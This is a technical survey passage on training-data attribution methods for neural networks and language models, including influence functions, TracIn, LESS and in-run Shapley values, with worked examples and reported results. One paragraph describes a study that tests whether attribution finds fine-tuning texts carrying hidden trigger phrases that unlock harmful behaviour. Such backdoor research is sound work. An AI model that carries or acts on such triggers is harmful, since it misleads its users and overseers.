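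Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth. They suspect that the earlier trend came from too few repetitions, since Basu and colleagues had reported no statistical tests. They also point out that a rank correlation can hide large errors in the size of the estimates. They show two cases with a correlation of about 0.85, but in only one do the estimates match the true loss differences after rescaling. When they continued training a digits network from its trained parameters, the test loss jumped around. This suggests that the model had left its original minimum, so the reference values may have been wrong as well as the scores.

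This reply weakens the case against influence functions more for tiny networks than for large ones. Epifano and colleagues computed influence for the last layer only, and the correlation still dropped sharply when they tested bigger networks. They conclude that the validation procedures are flawed, but could not determine exactly where those procedures fail.

### The question that damped scores answer

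Bae and colleagues split the difference between an influence score and true leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- The warm-start gap arises because retraining from random parameters and retraining from the trained ones can lead to different minima.
- The proximity gap comes from damping, which is equivalent to a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters.
- The non-convergence gap is the effect of the extra training that an unfinished model receives during retraining.
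- Linearisation error comes from extrapolating along a straight line, as when the earlier example predicted a shift of −1.5 instead of −2.
- Solver error comes from computing the inverse only approximately.

They removed 20 random examples one at a time and measured how far each part moved the model's outputs on the training data. The models ranged from logistic regression to a two-layer transformer trained on newspaper text. In logistic regression, all five parts were small. In the neural networks, the three gaps dominated, and in the transformer the non-convergence gap was the largest. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they saw no strong effect of depth.

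More damping makes the inverse easier to compute and keeps the parameters where the linear approximation is accurate, so it reduces the last two errors. But it also increases the proximity gap, so a researcher who tunes damping for numerical accuracy may get a more precise estimate of a quantity that is further from the effect of retraining.

Bae and colleagues define that question exactly. Let $\theta^s$ be the trained parameters, whether or not training had finished. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is the solution of

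$$\arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta,\theta^s) \;-\; \epsilon L(z;\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

where $D_i$ measures how far the prediction on training example $i$ has moved from the trained model's prediction. The middle term pushes the model to do worse on $z$, while the other two hold its predictions and parameters in place. For a language model, $D_i$ amounts to training on the model's own predicted probabilities instead of the real next tokens. The trained model already fits those perfectly, so further training alone would change nothing.

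Influence scores matched the PBRF far better than they matched retraining. For networks trained on handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues report these correlations with the influence scores:

| Network | Retrained from the original random parameters | Retrained from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
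| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 removed examples, chance often produces correlations as large as 0.4, positive or negative, so the two retraining columns show little more than the absence of a strong relationship. The agreement with the PBRF is much too strong to be due to chance, though the rank correlation for LeNet was only 0.52.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining, and that this is often good enough, for example for finding mislabelled data. That is a reasonable defence of using them for debugging. However, a publisher who wants to know how much worse the next model would be without its articles needs to know the effect of retraining, which a close match to the PBRF doesn't establish. The same caution applies to the 52-billion-parameter results, since Grosse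 and colleagues also set out to estimate the PBRF.

### Tests on fine-tuned language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA adapters. They compared two influence function methods, LiSSA and DataInf, with the plain dot product of the gradients, which ignores curvature. They also tried representation similarity, which compares the model's internal activations on the two texts without using gradients.

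In one experiment, the fine-tuning data contained 20 harmful instructions among harmless ones, and the query was a harmful reply from the fine-tuned model. With equal numbers of both kinds, the top-scoring instruction for Llama 2 was harmful in 92.5–95% of cases for all three gradient methods. With 230 harmless instructions, this fell to 0.1–7.3%. A random pick would have been right 8% of the time, so something systematic must have pushed harmless instructions to the top, perhaps unusually large gradients. Representation similarity was right in 97.7% of cases.

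The gradient methods also did much worse than representation similarity at matching sentences to training examples with the same emotion or the same grammatical task. They did well on simple arithmetic problems, with 98–99% accuracy for Llama 2. The gradient methods often failed to find texts with the right trigger when the training data contained several hidden trigger phrases that unlocked harmful behaviour.

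These results count against gradient scores as a search tool, but they are weaker evidence about how much each text contributed. Li, Zhao and colleagues assumed that texts of the same kind as the query influenced it most, and did not check this by removing them one at a time. This assumption favors methods that look for similar texts. They also fine-tuned models on the texts each method selected. Selection by representation similarity worked better for emotions and grammar, but for arithmetic all the selections worked about as well as each other and the full training set.

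Li, Zhao and colleagues give three explanations for the failures. The most convincing one concerns damping. If most directions have almost no curvature, the damped inverse is close to $I/\lambda$, and the score is little more than the dot product of the gradients divided by $\lambda$. Consistent with this, LiSSA and the plain dot product gave almost identical results in most tests. But the approximation holds only in directions where the damping is much larger than the curvature. With curvature 10 and damping 1, the true factor is 1/11, while the approximation gives 1, so curvature can still matter even when the Hessian is low-rank.

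They also found that the accuracy of gradient methods fluctuated during fine-tuning, which made it hard to tell when a model had converged. Their remaining argument is that changes in parameters do not track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful data raised the rate of harmful replies by about 91 percentage points, and fine-tuning on harmless data raised it by 0.24 points, but the parameters moved equally far in both cases. This argument is weaker than it seems, because the influence formula multiplies the parameter shift by the query gradient, so two shifts of the same length in different directions can get very different scores.

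### What happens in the limit of long training

Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive influence functions without assuming a unique minimum. They start from unrolled differentiation, which follows an example's effect through the actual training steps. Let $r_t$ be the rate at which the parameters at step $t$ change as the example's weight falls. Averaged over random batches, and up to a constant factor on the gradient, each step updates it by

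$$r_{t+1} = r_t + \eta_t\left(\nabla L(z) - H r_t\right)$$

The update stops when $H r = \nabla L(z)$, the same equation that defines the influence function. In the two-curvature example, $r$ converges to 1/10 = 0.1 in the steep direction and, much more slowly, to 0.1/0.01 = 10 in the nearly flat one. In a perfectly flat direction, $r$ keeps the value it accumulated earlier in training. If $\nabla L(z)$ still had a component in that direction, $r$ would grow forever.

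The theorem states that, under certain conditions, $r_t$ approaches the set of vectors of the form

$$H^{+}\nabla L(z) + r_{\text{flat}}$$

where the pseudoinverse $H^{+}$ inverts the curvature where there is some and ignores the flat directions. The leftover term $r_{\text{flat}}$ depends on the history of the run, and influence functions leave it out.

The conditions are much weaker than convexity, but still demanding. Training must use stochastic gradient descent with independently drawn batches, and the learning rate must shrink towards zero slowly enough that its sum is infinite while the sum of its squares is finite. The gradients and curvature must be bounded and change smoothly, and the parameters and $r_t$ must stay bounded. Training must end at a local minimum, because at a saddle point the response is likely to diverge. Near the minima, gradient descent must converge fast enough,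 and the nonzero curvatures must be bounded away from zero. The example's gradient must also have no component in the flat directions. The product model $ab$ satisfies this last condition. At (1, 2), every example's gradient is a multiple of (2, 1), which is perpendicular to the flat direction (1, −2). The same is true of any flat direction that comes from a symmetry shared by the example's loss and the average loss.

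Mlodozeniec and colleagues checked the theorem on UCI Concrete, a dataset for predicting the strength of concrete. Late in training, the changes predicted by influence functions and by unrolled differentiation had a correlation of about 90%, and they agreed more closely at smaller learning rates. The query gradient had a tiny component in the flat directions, so the missing term hardly affected the predictions.

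This experiment compares two estimates with each other, in a small network that trained for a long time. LLM pretraining typically uses Adam and makes about one pass through the data, so the theorem doesn't cover it. A nearly flat direction may be far from its limit when training stops, in which case a damped score can be closer to the truth than the undamped limit. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also offer a different explanation for the poor results that Basu and colleagues reported. If training is very noisy, scores will correlate badly with single retraining runs even when they predict the average effect well.

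### Correcting the size of a score

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects a narrower error, the one that gave −1.5 instead of −2 in the earlier example. In logistic regression, the method divides each example's influence by one minus that example's share of the curvature. For a group, it adds up the corrected parameter shifts, so it doesn't need a new matrix inversion for every group.

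Tests of the rescaled predictions used logistic regression on fixed features from images, sounds and text, and removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. The rescaled predictions were close to the results of retraining, while ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the effect. The two methods agreed under strong regularisation and differed most when there were few examples per parameter. One dataset had 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish but 2,048 features, so a single picture could supply most of the curvature in some direction. If a picture supplies 90% of the curvature, the correction makes its estimated influence ten times as large.

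The correction multiplies each example's influence by a positive number. This can change rankings and group totals but not the sign of an individual score, so it would not fix the sign problem in the two-curvature example. The theory also assumes a convex loss, and the experiments trained only the final classifier.

### Replacing the inverse with sampling

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse altogether. They make many slightly different versions of the trained model, record each version's loss on the training example and on the query, and compute the covariance of the two:

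$$c(z,q) \approx \mathrm{Cov}\left(L(z;\theta),\,L(q;\theta)\right)$$

A training example gets a positive score if versions of the model that do badly on it also tend to do badly on the query. Kreer and colleagues produce these versions by continuing training with small batches, adding random noise at every step, and pulling the parameters back towards their trained values with a force of strength $\gamma$. The parameters move far in flat directions and stay close in steep ones, so the samples reflect the curvature without the need to compute a Hessian.

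When the loss is roughly quadratic, the leading term of the covariance is the ordinary damped score with damping $\gamma$. Users therefore still have to choose $\gamma$, along with a step size and a temperature that controls how widely the samples spread. But the method also captures effects that the quadratic approximation misses, and it works for any kind of layer.

On CIFAR-10, Kreer and colleagues found that the sampling method predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC. It did slightly better with small training sets and slightly worse with large ones, though both methods' LDS varied considerably between repetitions. For language, they fine-tuned Pythia-14M on 100 random halves of a set of Wikipedia texts. The sampling method did worse here, with an LDS of 0.110 even after a wide search for good settings, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for the plain dot product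 of the gradients. All three had standard deviations above 0.1, so EK-FAC's curvature correction brought no clear gain over the dot product.

For one picture of a lemon, the sampling method scored pictures of oranges as helpful, while EK-FAC scored them as harmful. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be right, because oranges could help a model recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell a lemon from an orange. If so, the sampling settings would determine which effect the score reflects, much as damping determined the sign in the two-curvature example.

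Which method is faster depends on the task. Every sampled version of the model has to process all the training examples and queries, and for the small image classifier EK-FAC was about five times faster. For the largest Pythia models in the comparison, with 400 training texts and 18 queries, sampling was about a hundred times faster because it skips the slow fitting of the curvature matrix. In slides for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Kreer and colleagues list the choice of settings as an open problem and report that the method has so far been scaled to about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens.

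## Computing a TracIn score from checkpoints

TracIn follows the query loss through the training run and credits the change at each step to the example used at that step. Unlike an influence function, which starts from the finished model, it needs no inverse Hessian, and training doesn't have to end at a minimum. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), who introduced the method in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, present it as an explanation of how the query loss changed between the start and the end of training. The change credited to an example can be far from the effect of removing that example, even when the calculation is exact.

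### Crediting each step

Suppose that every training step uses a single example, and let $z_t$ be the one used at step $t$. Ideal TracIn adds up the falls in query loss at the steps that used $z$:

$$\text{TracIn}_{\text{ideal}}(z,q)=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\left[L(q;\theta_t)-L(q;\theta_{t+1})\right]$$

Each step belongs to exactly one example, so adding the credits of all examples adds the changes at all $T$ steps. Every intermediate loss then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the first and last losses remain:

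$$\sum_z \text{TracIn}_{\text{ideal}}(z,q)=L(q;\theta_0)-L(q;\theta_T)$$

If the query loss falls from 9 to 3 during training, the credits sum to 6.

A practical formula replaces the measured falls with gradients. A small step changes the query loss by roughly the query gradient times the step, and in plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) the step is $-\eta_t\nabla L(z;\theta_t)$. This gives the first-order approximation:

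$$L(q;\theta_t)-L(q;\theta_{t+1})\approx\eta_t\,\nabla L(q;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z;\theta_t)$$

Pruthi and colleagues checked the formula on a network with 240,000 parameters trained on handwritten digits. For 100 test images, the predicted and actual changes at individual steps had a correlation of 0.978. The predictions therefore tracked the actual changes closely, but they could still have had a constant error in size, which correlation doesn't measure.

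### Two copies of the same example

A model has one parameter, $\theta$, which starts at 0. The loss on a number $x$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-x)^2$, and the learning rate is 0.5. The training set contains two copies of the number 2, training uses each copy once, and the query is also 2.

At the first step the gradient is 0 − 2 = −2, so the parameter moves to 1 and the query loss falls from 2 to 0.5. At the second step the gradient is −1, the parameter moves to 1.5, and the loss falls to 0.125.

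| | First copy | Second copy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal TracIn | 1.5 | 0.375 | 1.875 |
| First-order formula | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Retraining without that copy | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

The first-order formula is a third too high at both steps because it treats the loss as a straight line, while the slope shrinks during the step. Its two credits add up to more than the initial loss. With a learning rate of 0.05, the overestimate at each step would be under 3%.

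Ideal TracIn differs from retraining for another reason. The first copy's step lowered the query loss by 1.5, but without that copy, the second would have made up for most of the reduction. It would have taken the parameter from 0 to 1 by itself, and the query loss would have ended at 0.5 instead of 0.125.

Pruthi and colleagues count this case in TracIn's favour, since leave-one-out effects undervalue duplicates. The ideal credits add up to the whole fall of 1.875, while the leave-one-out effects add up to only 0.75. But the first copy gets four times as much credit as the second only because it comes first. The Shapley value gives each copy the average of the two credits, (1.5 + 0.375)/2 ≈ 0.94.

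### From steps to checkpoints

Developers rarely keep the parameters from every step, so Pruthi and colleagues use the $k$ checkpoints that were saved:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,q)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(q;\theta_{t_i})\cdot\nabla L(z;\theta_{t_i})$$

The formula assumes that training uses every example once between two checkpoints, at a constant learning rate, and it takes both gradients at the first checkpoint after that use. In the two-copy example, a single checkpoint at the end gives each copy 0.5 × (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.125. A checkpoint halfway would instead give each copy 0.5. The copies now tie because the calculation ignores their order. Pruthi and colleagues regard this as an improvement, since the order changes from run to run. However, the size of the score depends heavily on where the checkpoints fall.

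Small models trained over many epochs normally use every example once between checkpoints. In one-epoch pretraining, a text appears in a single batch, but the formula adds a term for it at every checkpoint. The sum then estimates how much the text would have helped if the model had trained on it at each of those points. Pruthi and colleagues accept this interpretation and note that it also allows scoring texts outside the training set. A text the model never trained on can therefore get a high score, even though its true contribution is zero.

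"Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent" recommends choosing checkpoints where the loss is falling steadily, and more of them where it falls fast, because the loss fluctuates too much early in training and the gradients are tiny after convergence. On handwritten digits, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step calculation better than the last checkpoint. On CIFAR-10 with some labels deliberately changed, TracIn found more of the mislabelled deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more of the mislabelled trucks with a later one, probably because the network learns different classes at different times.

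The best-known adaptation of TracIn to language models is LESS, which chooses fine-tuning data for a particular task. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used it to pick 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 with a LoRA adapter on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs, saving a checkpoint after each. At these checkpoints they computed gradients for the whole pool, projected each gradient to 8,192 numbers, and compared the results with the gradients of a few examples of the target task. The model had not trained on most of the pool, so most of the scores are hypothetical in the sense just described.

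Using more checkpoints improved the results. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 46.0 over three benchmarks when trained on randomly selected data, 47.8 when the selection used one checkpoint, and 49.3 when it used four. Selecting data with gradients from the pretrained model, with no warm-up, gave an average of 46.2, barely better than random selection. Xia and colleagues suspect that gradients change a lot when instruction tuning begins.

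### Batches, momentum and Adam

Training steps use batches, and there is no obvious way to divide the actual change in loss among a batch's examples. The first-order formula avoids this problem because the batch gradient is the average of the examples' gradients. Each example gets its own dot product, multiplied by the learning rate and divided by the batch size. The checkpoint formula above leaves out the division by batch size. This doesn't affect the ranking if the batch size is constant, but with a batch size of 128, the scores are 128 times too large as estimates of the change in loss.

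Adam complicates TracIn further because it uses a running average of gradients, which typically keeps nine-tenths of the old value and adds one-tenth of the new gradient. An example's gradient therefore has a weight of 0.1 at its own step, 0.09 at the next, 0.081 at the one after, and so on. Most of the weight at any step belongs to earlier examples, so even ideal TracIn would credit part of each change to the wrong examples.

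Adam also divides each parameter's update by the recent size of that parameter's gradient, which can reverse a score's sign. For example, a training gradient of (3, −1) and a query gradient of (1, 2) have a dot product of 3 − 2 = 1, so the training example looks helpful. If the recent gradient sizes are 10 and 1, Adam turns the training gradient into (0.3, −1), and the dot product becomes 0.3 − 2 = −1.7.

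LESS deals with this by replacing the training gradient with the Adam update the example would have produced, using the running averages saved during the warm-up. The correction made surprisingly little difference to data selection. In a test with a warm-up on the full pool, the Adam version averaged 50.5 and the SGD version 49.7, against 46.0 for random selection. But a method can pick a reasonable 5% of a pool and still rank individual examples badly.

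*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the rankings by comparing the scores with trajectory-specific leave-one-out effects measured by retraining. It mainly tested SGD-influence, a close relative of TracIn that also follows an example's effect through the later steps. SGD-influence uses the query gradient of the finished model, and for the first of the two copies it multiplies the effect of the parameter step by 1 − 0.5 to account for the one step that follows. This gives 0.25 for each copy. For the first copy, that is much closer to the true 0.375 than TracIn's 2.0, but for the second it is no closer than TracIn's 0.5.

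SGD-influence still assumes plain SGD. Deng and colleagues therefore developed AdamW-influence, which also follows the effect through the running averages of AdamW, the variant of Adam now standard for language models. These are some of the rank correlations with the measured effects in models trained with AdamW:

| Model | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
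| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

When Deng and colleagues trained a small digits network with plain SGD, the advantage reversed: SGD-influence scored 0.71 and AdamW-influence 0.05 at a learning rate of 0.001. The improvement therefore comes from matching the optimiser, which roughly triples the memory and computation of the scoring pass. Ordinary random projection doesn't work because it mixes parameters that Adam scales separately, so for the language models Deng and colleagues kept random subsets of the parameters and averaged the scores from ten subsets.

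Most of the remaining error comes from the straight-line approximation. This error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in the run, as small errors accumulate. Rankings within a batch were almost perfect for examples used near the end. Floating-point rounding and other hardware effects add a little more error, which no attribution method can remove. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that estimates each example's error without retraining. Its ranking of the errors had a correlation of 0.83–0.89 with the true ranking, though they tested it only on small networks trained on digits.

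These findings suggest looking only a few steps ahead when choosing data during training. In a digits network, the best horizon was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and 25 steps at 0.0001. When Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on half of the available examples, selection by TracIn led to a test perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of 2.15. Selection by AdamW-influence led to 1.96 when the scores were computed from a finished run and 1.89 when they were computed during training with a horizon of two steps. The comparison had no random-selection baseline, and it used a learning rate almost seven times the highest at which they had checked the rankings for this model.

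### Which layers to include

The dot product over all parameters is the sum of the dot products for each layer, so leaving out layers saves computation but omits their contribution to the score. Many implementations use only one layer or a few. The choice matters because different layers can give the same example scores of opposite sign. In 2022, Yeh and colleagues concluded that the word embeddings, the first layer of a language model, work best. They argued that in later layers, large gradients from different examples cancel out during training, so these gradients inflate scores without changing the model much.

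Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, reached a different conclusion. They added wrong labels to eight language tasks, fine-tuned four models, and scored the training examples with each group of layers separately. Then they removed the lowest-scoring 30% and retrained, with ten seeds per setting. For Mistral 7B, early and middle attention layers generally gave the best results and the final classification layer usually gave the worst, with a gap of 10–15%. Their measure of cancellation had little or no correlation with accuracy after retraining. But for TracIn on RoBERTa-Large, the smallest model, the embeddings were still the best choice.

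The method of combining layers can matter as much as the choice of layers. Vitel and Chhabra also let each layer and validation example vote for the training examples with the lowest scores, which kept a few huge scores from outweighing the rest. With voting, TracIn on Mistral's final layer rose from twelfth place among the tested settings to first. When they averaged the scores for Llama 3.2 1B, no choice of layers did better than removing examples at random. All of these tests measure how well scores find wrong labels, and different layers may be better for estimating how much a correctly labelled text contributes.

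### Dot product or cosine

The dot product of two gradients equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. The query gradient's length is the same for every training text, so the ranking depends on the training gradient's length and direction. If the query gradient has length 1, a text whose gradient has length 2 and cosine 0.5 scores 1, while a text whose gradient has length 40 and cosine 0.05 scores 2. The second text ranks higher even though its gradient is almost at right angles to the query gradient, and it will also rank high for many unrelated queries.

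Large gradients often come from texts the model predicts badly. For a single token, the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's output score is that token's probability minus one, so its size is 0.9 when the probability is 0.1 and only 0.01 when the probability is 0.99. Hammoudeh and Lowd call the resulting bias a low-loss penalty because it lowers the ranking of examples the model has already learned.

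This bias can help with debugging. In their main test, Pruthi and colleagues changed a tenth of the CIFAR-10 labels and scored each training image with itself as the query. The top fifth of the TracIn ranking contained over 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with under 50% for influence functions. But when the example and the query are the same, the dot product is the squared length of the gradient. So the test shows that mislabelled images have long gradients, but gives little evidence about how much one image contributes to predictions on another.

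For text, length in tokens adds a second bias, whose direction depends on how the loss is defined. If the loss is a sum over tokens, long texts tend to have long gradients. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), which introduced TrackStar, Chang and colleagues found that scoring without normalisation often brought up long, irrelevant texts. Such outliers would also distort payments based on scores, a concern addressed in *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026). If the loss is an average, the token gradients partly cancel, and short texts have the longest gradients. If the token gradients were independent noise, the average of 100 would be a tenth as long as a single one.

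LESS uses averages, so the dot product favoured short answers. Xia and colleagues compared it with the cosine, which ignores gradient length, on MMLU (multiple-choice questions), TydiQA (questions in several languages) and BBH (reasoning problems). Each cell gives the benchmark score and, in brackets, the average length of the selected examples in tokens:

| Benchmark | Random | Dot product | Cosine |
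|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 (105) | 47.3 (11) | 50.2 (15) |
| TydiQA | 52.7 (105) | 52.3 (20) | 56.2 (44) |
| BBH | 38.9 (105) | 37.4 (19) | 41.5 (101) |

The dot product did slightly worse than random selection on two of the three.

Selecting texts by cosine works better, but the cosine ignores gradient size. A text that the model already predicts almost perfectly has a tiny gradient and barely changes the parameters, yet its cosine can be as high as that of a text that changes them a lot. Cosines also no longer add up to the fall in query loss, so they don't measure how much a text contributed, and neither do TrackStar's scores.

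Normalising also does not ensure that a high score reflects shared content. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false, lettered options and structured data. After correction for noise, the cosine between gradients was about 0.4 for different benchmarks in similar formats, but close to zero for the same benchmark in different kinds of format. In the selection that Xia and colleagues released for MMLU, examples with letter answers were 3.7 times as common as in the full pool.

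Xia and colleagues argued that LESS detects the type of reasoning and not just surface features, citing a Bengali question for which it chose an English question-answering example. But the two examples also share a format, which could explain the choice equally well. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, training on the right format often improves benchmark results. TracIn estimates a fall in loss, and learning to answer with a single letter lowers the loss on multiple-choice questions. A high score can therefore be correct even if the text taught the model nothing about the subject.

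### Scoring examples during training

If the queries are available before training starts, checkpoints are unnecessary. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) treats each update as a game in which the players are the examples in the batch and the payoff is the fall in query loss. An example's value is the sum of its Shapley values over all steps, and the values of all examples add up to the total fall. Under the first-order approximation, an example adds the same amount to the payoff whichever other examples are in the subset, so its Shapley value is its own dot product and the method reduces to TracIn computed at every step. Even the exact Shapley calculation covers only examples in the same batch, so with one example per step the two copies would still get 1.5 and 0.375.

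The dot products need little extra computation because each token's gradient in a layer is an outer product. The dot product of two tokens' gradients is therefore the dot product of their activations times the dot product of their output gradients. For the GPT2-small layer described earlier, this means comparing two pairs of short vectors instead of two lists of 2.4 million numbers. The main drawback is that new queries require another training run, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out.

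The original version assumes SGD. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated Shapley values by retraining the same model on the same data with SGD and with Adam, and the two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06. Some of this disagreement may be sampling noise, since such estimates vary with the random subsets used. The paper's Adam version of the in-run method reached a correlation above 0.99 with the actual changes in loss, compared with about 0.74 for the SGD version, and training ran at about 95% of its normal speed. To make the contributions additive, Ding and colleagues hold Adam's running averages fixed at each step, so the 0.99 doesn't cover an example's effect on later steps through those averages.

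Yang, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation*, simplified the calculation further. They add up the similarity of the activations over all layers but compare gradients only at the output, which avoids passing gradients back through the whole network. While training a 125-million-parameter model, they checked the scores of 16 examples at each of 100 checkpoints against Shapley values from 1,000 random orderings. The average correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the version that uses gradients from every layer, whose correlation once dropped to about −0.2. Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to avoiding the noise that builds up as gradients pass back through the layers.

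Filtering out examples with negative scores during fine-tuning on four language tasks removed about half the data or more and raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points. In pretraining, the same filter removed 135 examples over 10,000 batches and lowered perplexity from 8.086690 to 8.086686.

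## How the order of the training data changes an example's value

TracIn can give two copies of a text different scores depending on when each appeared in training. An influence function gives them the same score because it uses the gradients and curvature of the finished model, where both copies have the same gradient. But two copies can contribute very different amounts, because LLM pretraining usually stops well short of a minimum and the learning rate changes along the way. Equal scores would be correct if training always reached the same minimum, whatever the order of the data.

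### Two copies at different learning rates

In the earlier TracIn example, the parameter starts at 0 and the query and both training examples are the number 2. If the learning rate is instead 0.5 at the first step and 0.1 at the second, the first step moves the parameter to 1 and the second moves it to 1.1, which leaves a query loss of 0.405.

Without the first copy, the model takes only the small step, from 0 to 0.2. Without the second, it stops at 1.

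| | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Query loss without it | 1.620 | 0.500 |
| True contribution | 1.215 | 0.095 |
| Influence function score | 0.405 | 0.405 |

Both gradients in the finished model are −0.9, so the influence function gives each copy ½ × (−0.9) × (−0.9) = 0.405. That is a third of the first copy's true contribution and more than four times the second's. Swapping the two learning rates would swap the true contributions but leave the scores unchanged. In a real network, the gradients and the curvature also change during training, so an example's position can matter even at a constant learning rate.

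The true contributions in the table are trajectory-specific leave-one-out effects, a notion that Hara and colleagues introduced in 2019. For a text $z$ that training used at step $s$, the effect is

$$c_s(z,q) = L(q;\theta'_T) - L(q;\theta_T)$$

Here $\theta'_T$ are the final parameters of an otherwise identical run that skips $z$ at that step. A text used in several epochs has a separate effect for each use.

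### Following a removal to the end of training

Measuring such an effect directly means rerunning training from step $s$ for every text. Unrolled differentiation estimates it from the original run alone. Let $\delta_t = \theta'_t - \theta_t$ be the gap between the two runs. At step $s$, the altered run leaves out the share of the update that came from $z$, which opens a gap of

$$\delta_{s+1} = \frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}\nabla L(z;\theta_s)$$

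From then on both runs use the same batches, but they compute gradients at slightly different parameters. If the gap is small, the gradients differ by about $H_t\delta_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on batch $B_t$. Each later step therefore changes the gap to

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx \delta_t - \eta_t H_t\delta_t = (I - \eta_t H_t)\,\delta_t$$

Repeating this for all remaining steps and multiplying by the final query gradient gives the unrolled formula:

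$$c_s(z,q) \approx \frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}\,\nabla L(q;\theta_T)^\top\left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_t H_t)\right]\nabla L(z;\theta_s)$$

The formula gives 0.5 × (−0.9) × (1 − 0.1) × (−2) = 0.81 for the first copy and 0.1 × (−0.9) × (−1) = 0.09 for the second. It gets the parameter gap exactly right in this example. The first score falls short of 1.215 only because the formula treats the query loss as linear across that large gap.

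The factors in the product determine how long an effect lasts. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 5, the gap halves at every step, and less than 0.1% of it remains after ten. With a curvature of 0.01, 99% remains after ten steps. In a direction of negative curvature, the factor is above 1, so the gap grows.

### How later texts erase earlier credit

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* rewrites the product in a form that shows which later texts reduce an earlier one's effect. It replaces each batch's Hessian with the sum of the outer products of its texts' gradients, which is the empirical Fisher approximation again. Let $v(z)$ be the gap that removing $z$ leaves at the end of training, which the paper calls a data value embedding. If updates add up the gradients in a batch instead of averaging them, then

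$$v(z) = \eta_s\nabla L(z;\theta_s) - \eta_s\sum_{t>s}\sum_{y\in B_t}\left[\nabla L(y;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z;\theta_s)\right]v(y)$$

The first term comes from the text's own step. For each later text $y$, the formula subtracts a multiple of $y$'s embedding, and the multiple is larger when the two texts' gradients are more similar. In the two-copy example, the first copy starts with 0.5 × (−2) = −1. The second copy's embedding is −0.1 and the dot product of the gradients is 2, so the correction is 0.5 × 2 × (−0.1) = −0.1. Subtracting it gives −0.9. Multiplying this by the query gradient gives the first copy a credit of 0.81, down from 0.90 before the correction.

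An early text about quantum computing thus loses much of its effect if many later texts cover the subject. This differs from forgetting, because the model may still know the material well at the end of training. It would have learned it from the later texts even without the early one. A later text whose gradient points in the opposite direction also reduces the early text's effect, because reversing a gradient doesn't change its outer product with itself.

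The calculation runs backwards from the last step, using one matrix per layer to track what the later texts subtract. It needs the gradient of every text at the step that used it, so the training run has to save compressed gradients as it goes. With these saved for Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, scoring ran at about 668 texts per second on one Nvidia A100 chip, compared with 42 for LoGra. But anyone who has only the checkpoints of an old run would have to repeat the training.

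In a small digits network trained with plain SGD, the embeddings predicted the ranking of the measured effects well, while the influence function scores barely correlated with those effects. In another test, GPT-2 was trained on Wikipedia articles for three epochs, and one of the training texts, about a military video game, was used as the query. After the first epoch, a different text, about war history, scored highest. The query's own copy in the training data scored highest only after the second and third epochs.

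### Early, middle and late texts

During Pythia-410M's training on 1% of the Pile, a public collection of texts, the average embedding scores of its batches were very high for a brief opening phase, low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually until the end. The paper explains that the opening scores are high because gradients start large and shrink fast, so later steps are too small to undo the early ones. After that, the gradients stay at a similar size, and the earlier a text comes, the more later texts undo its effect.

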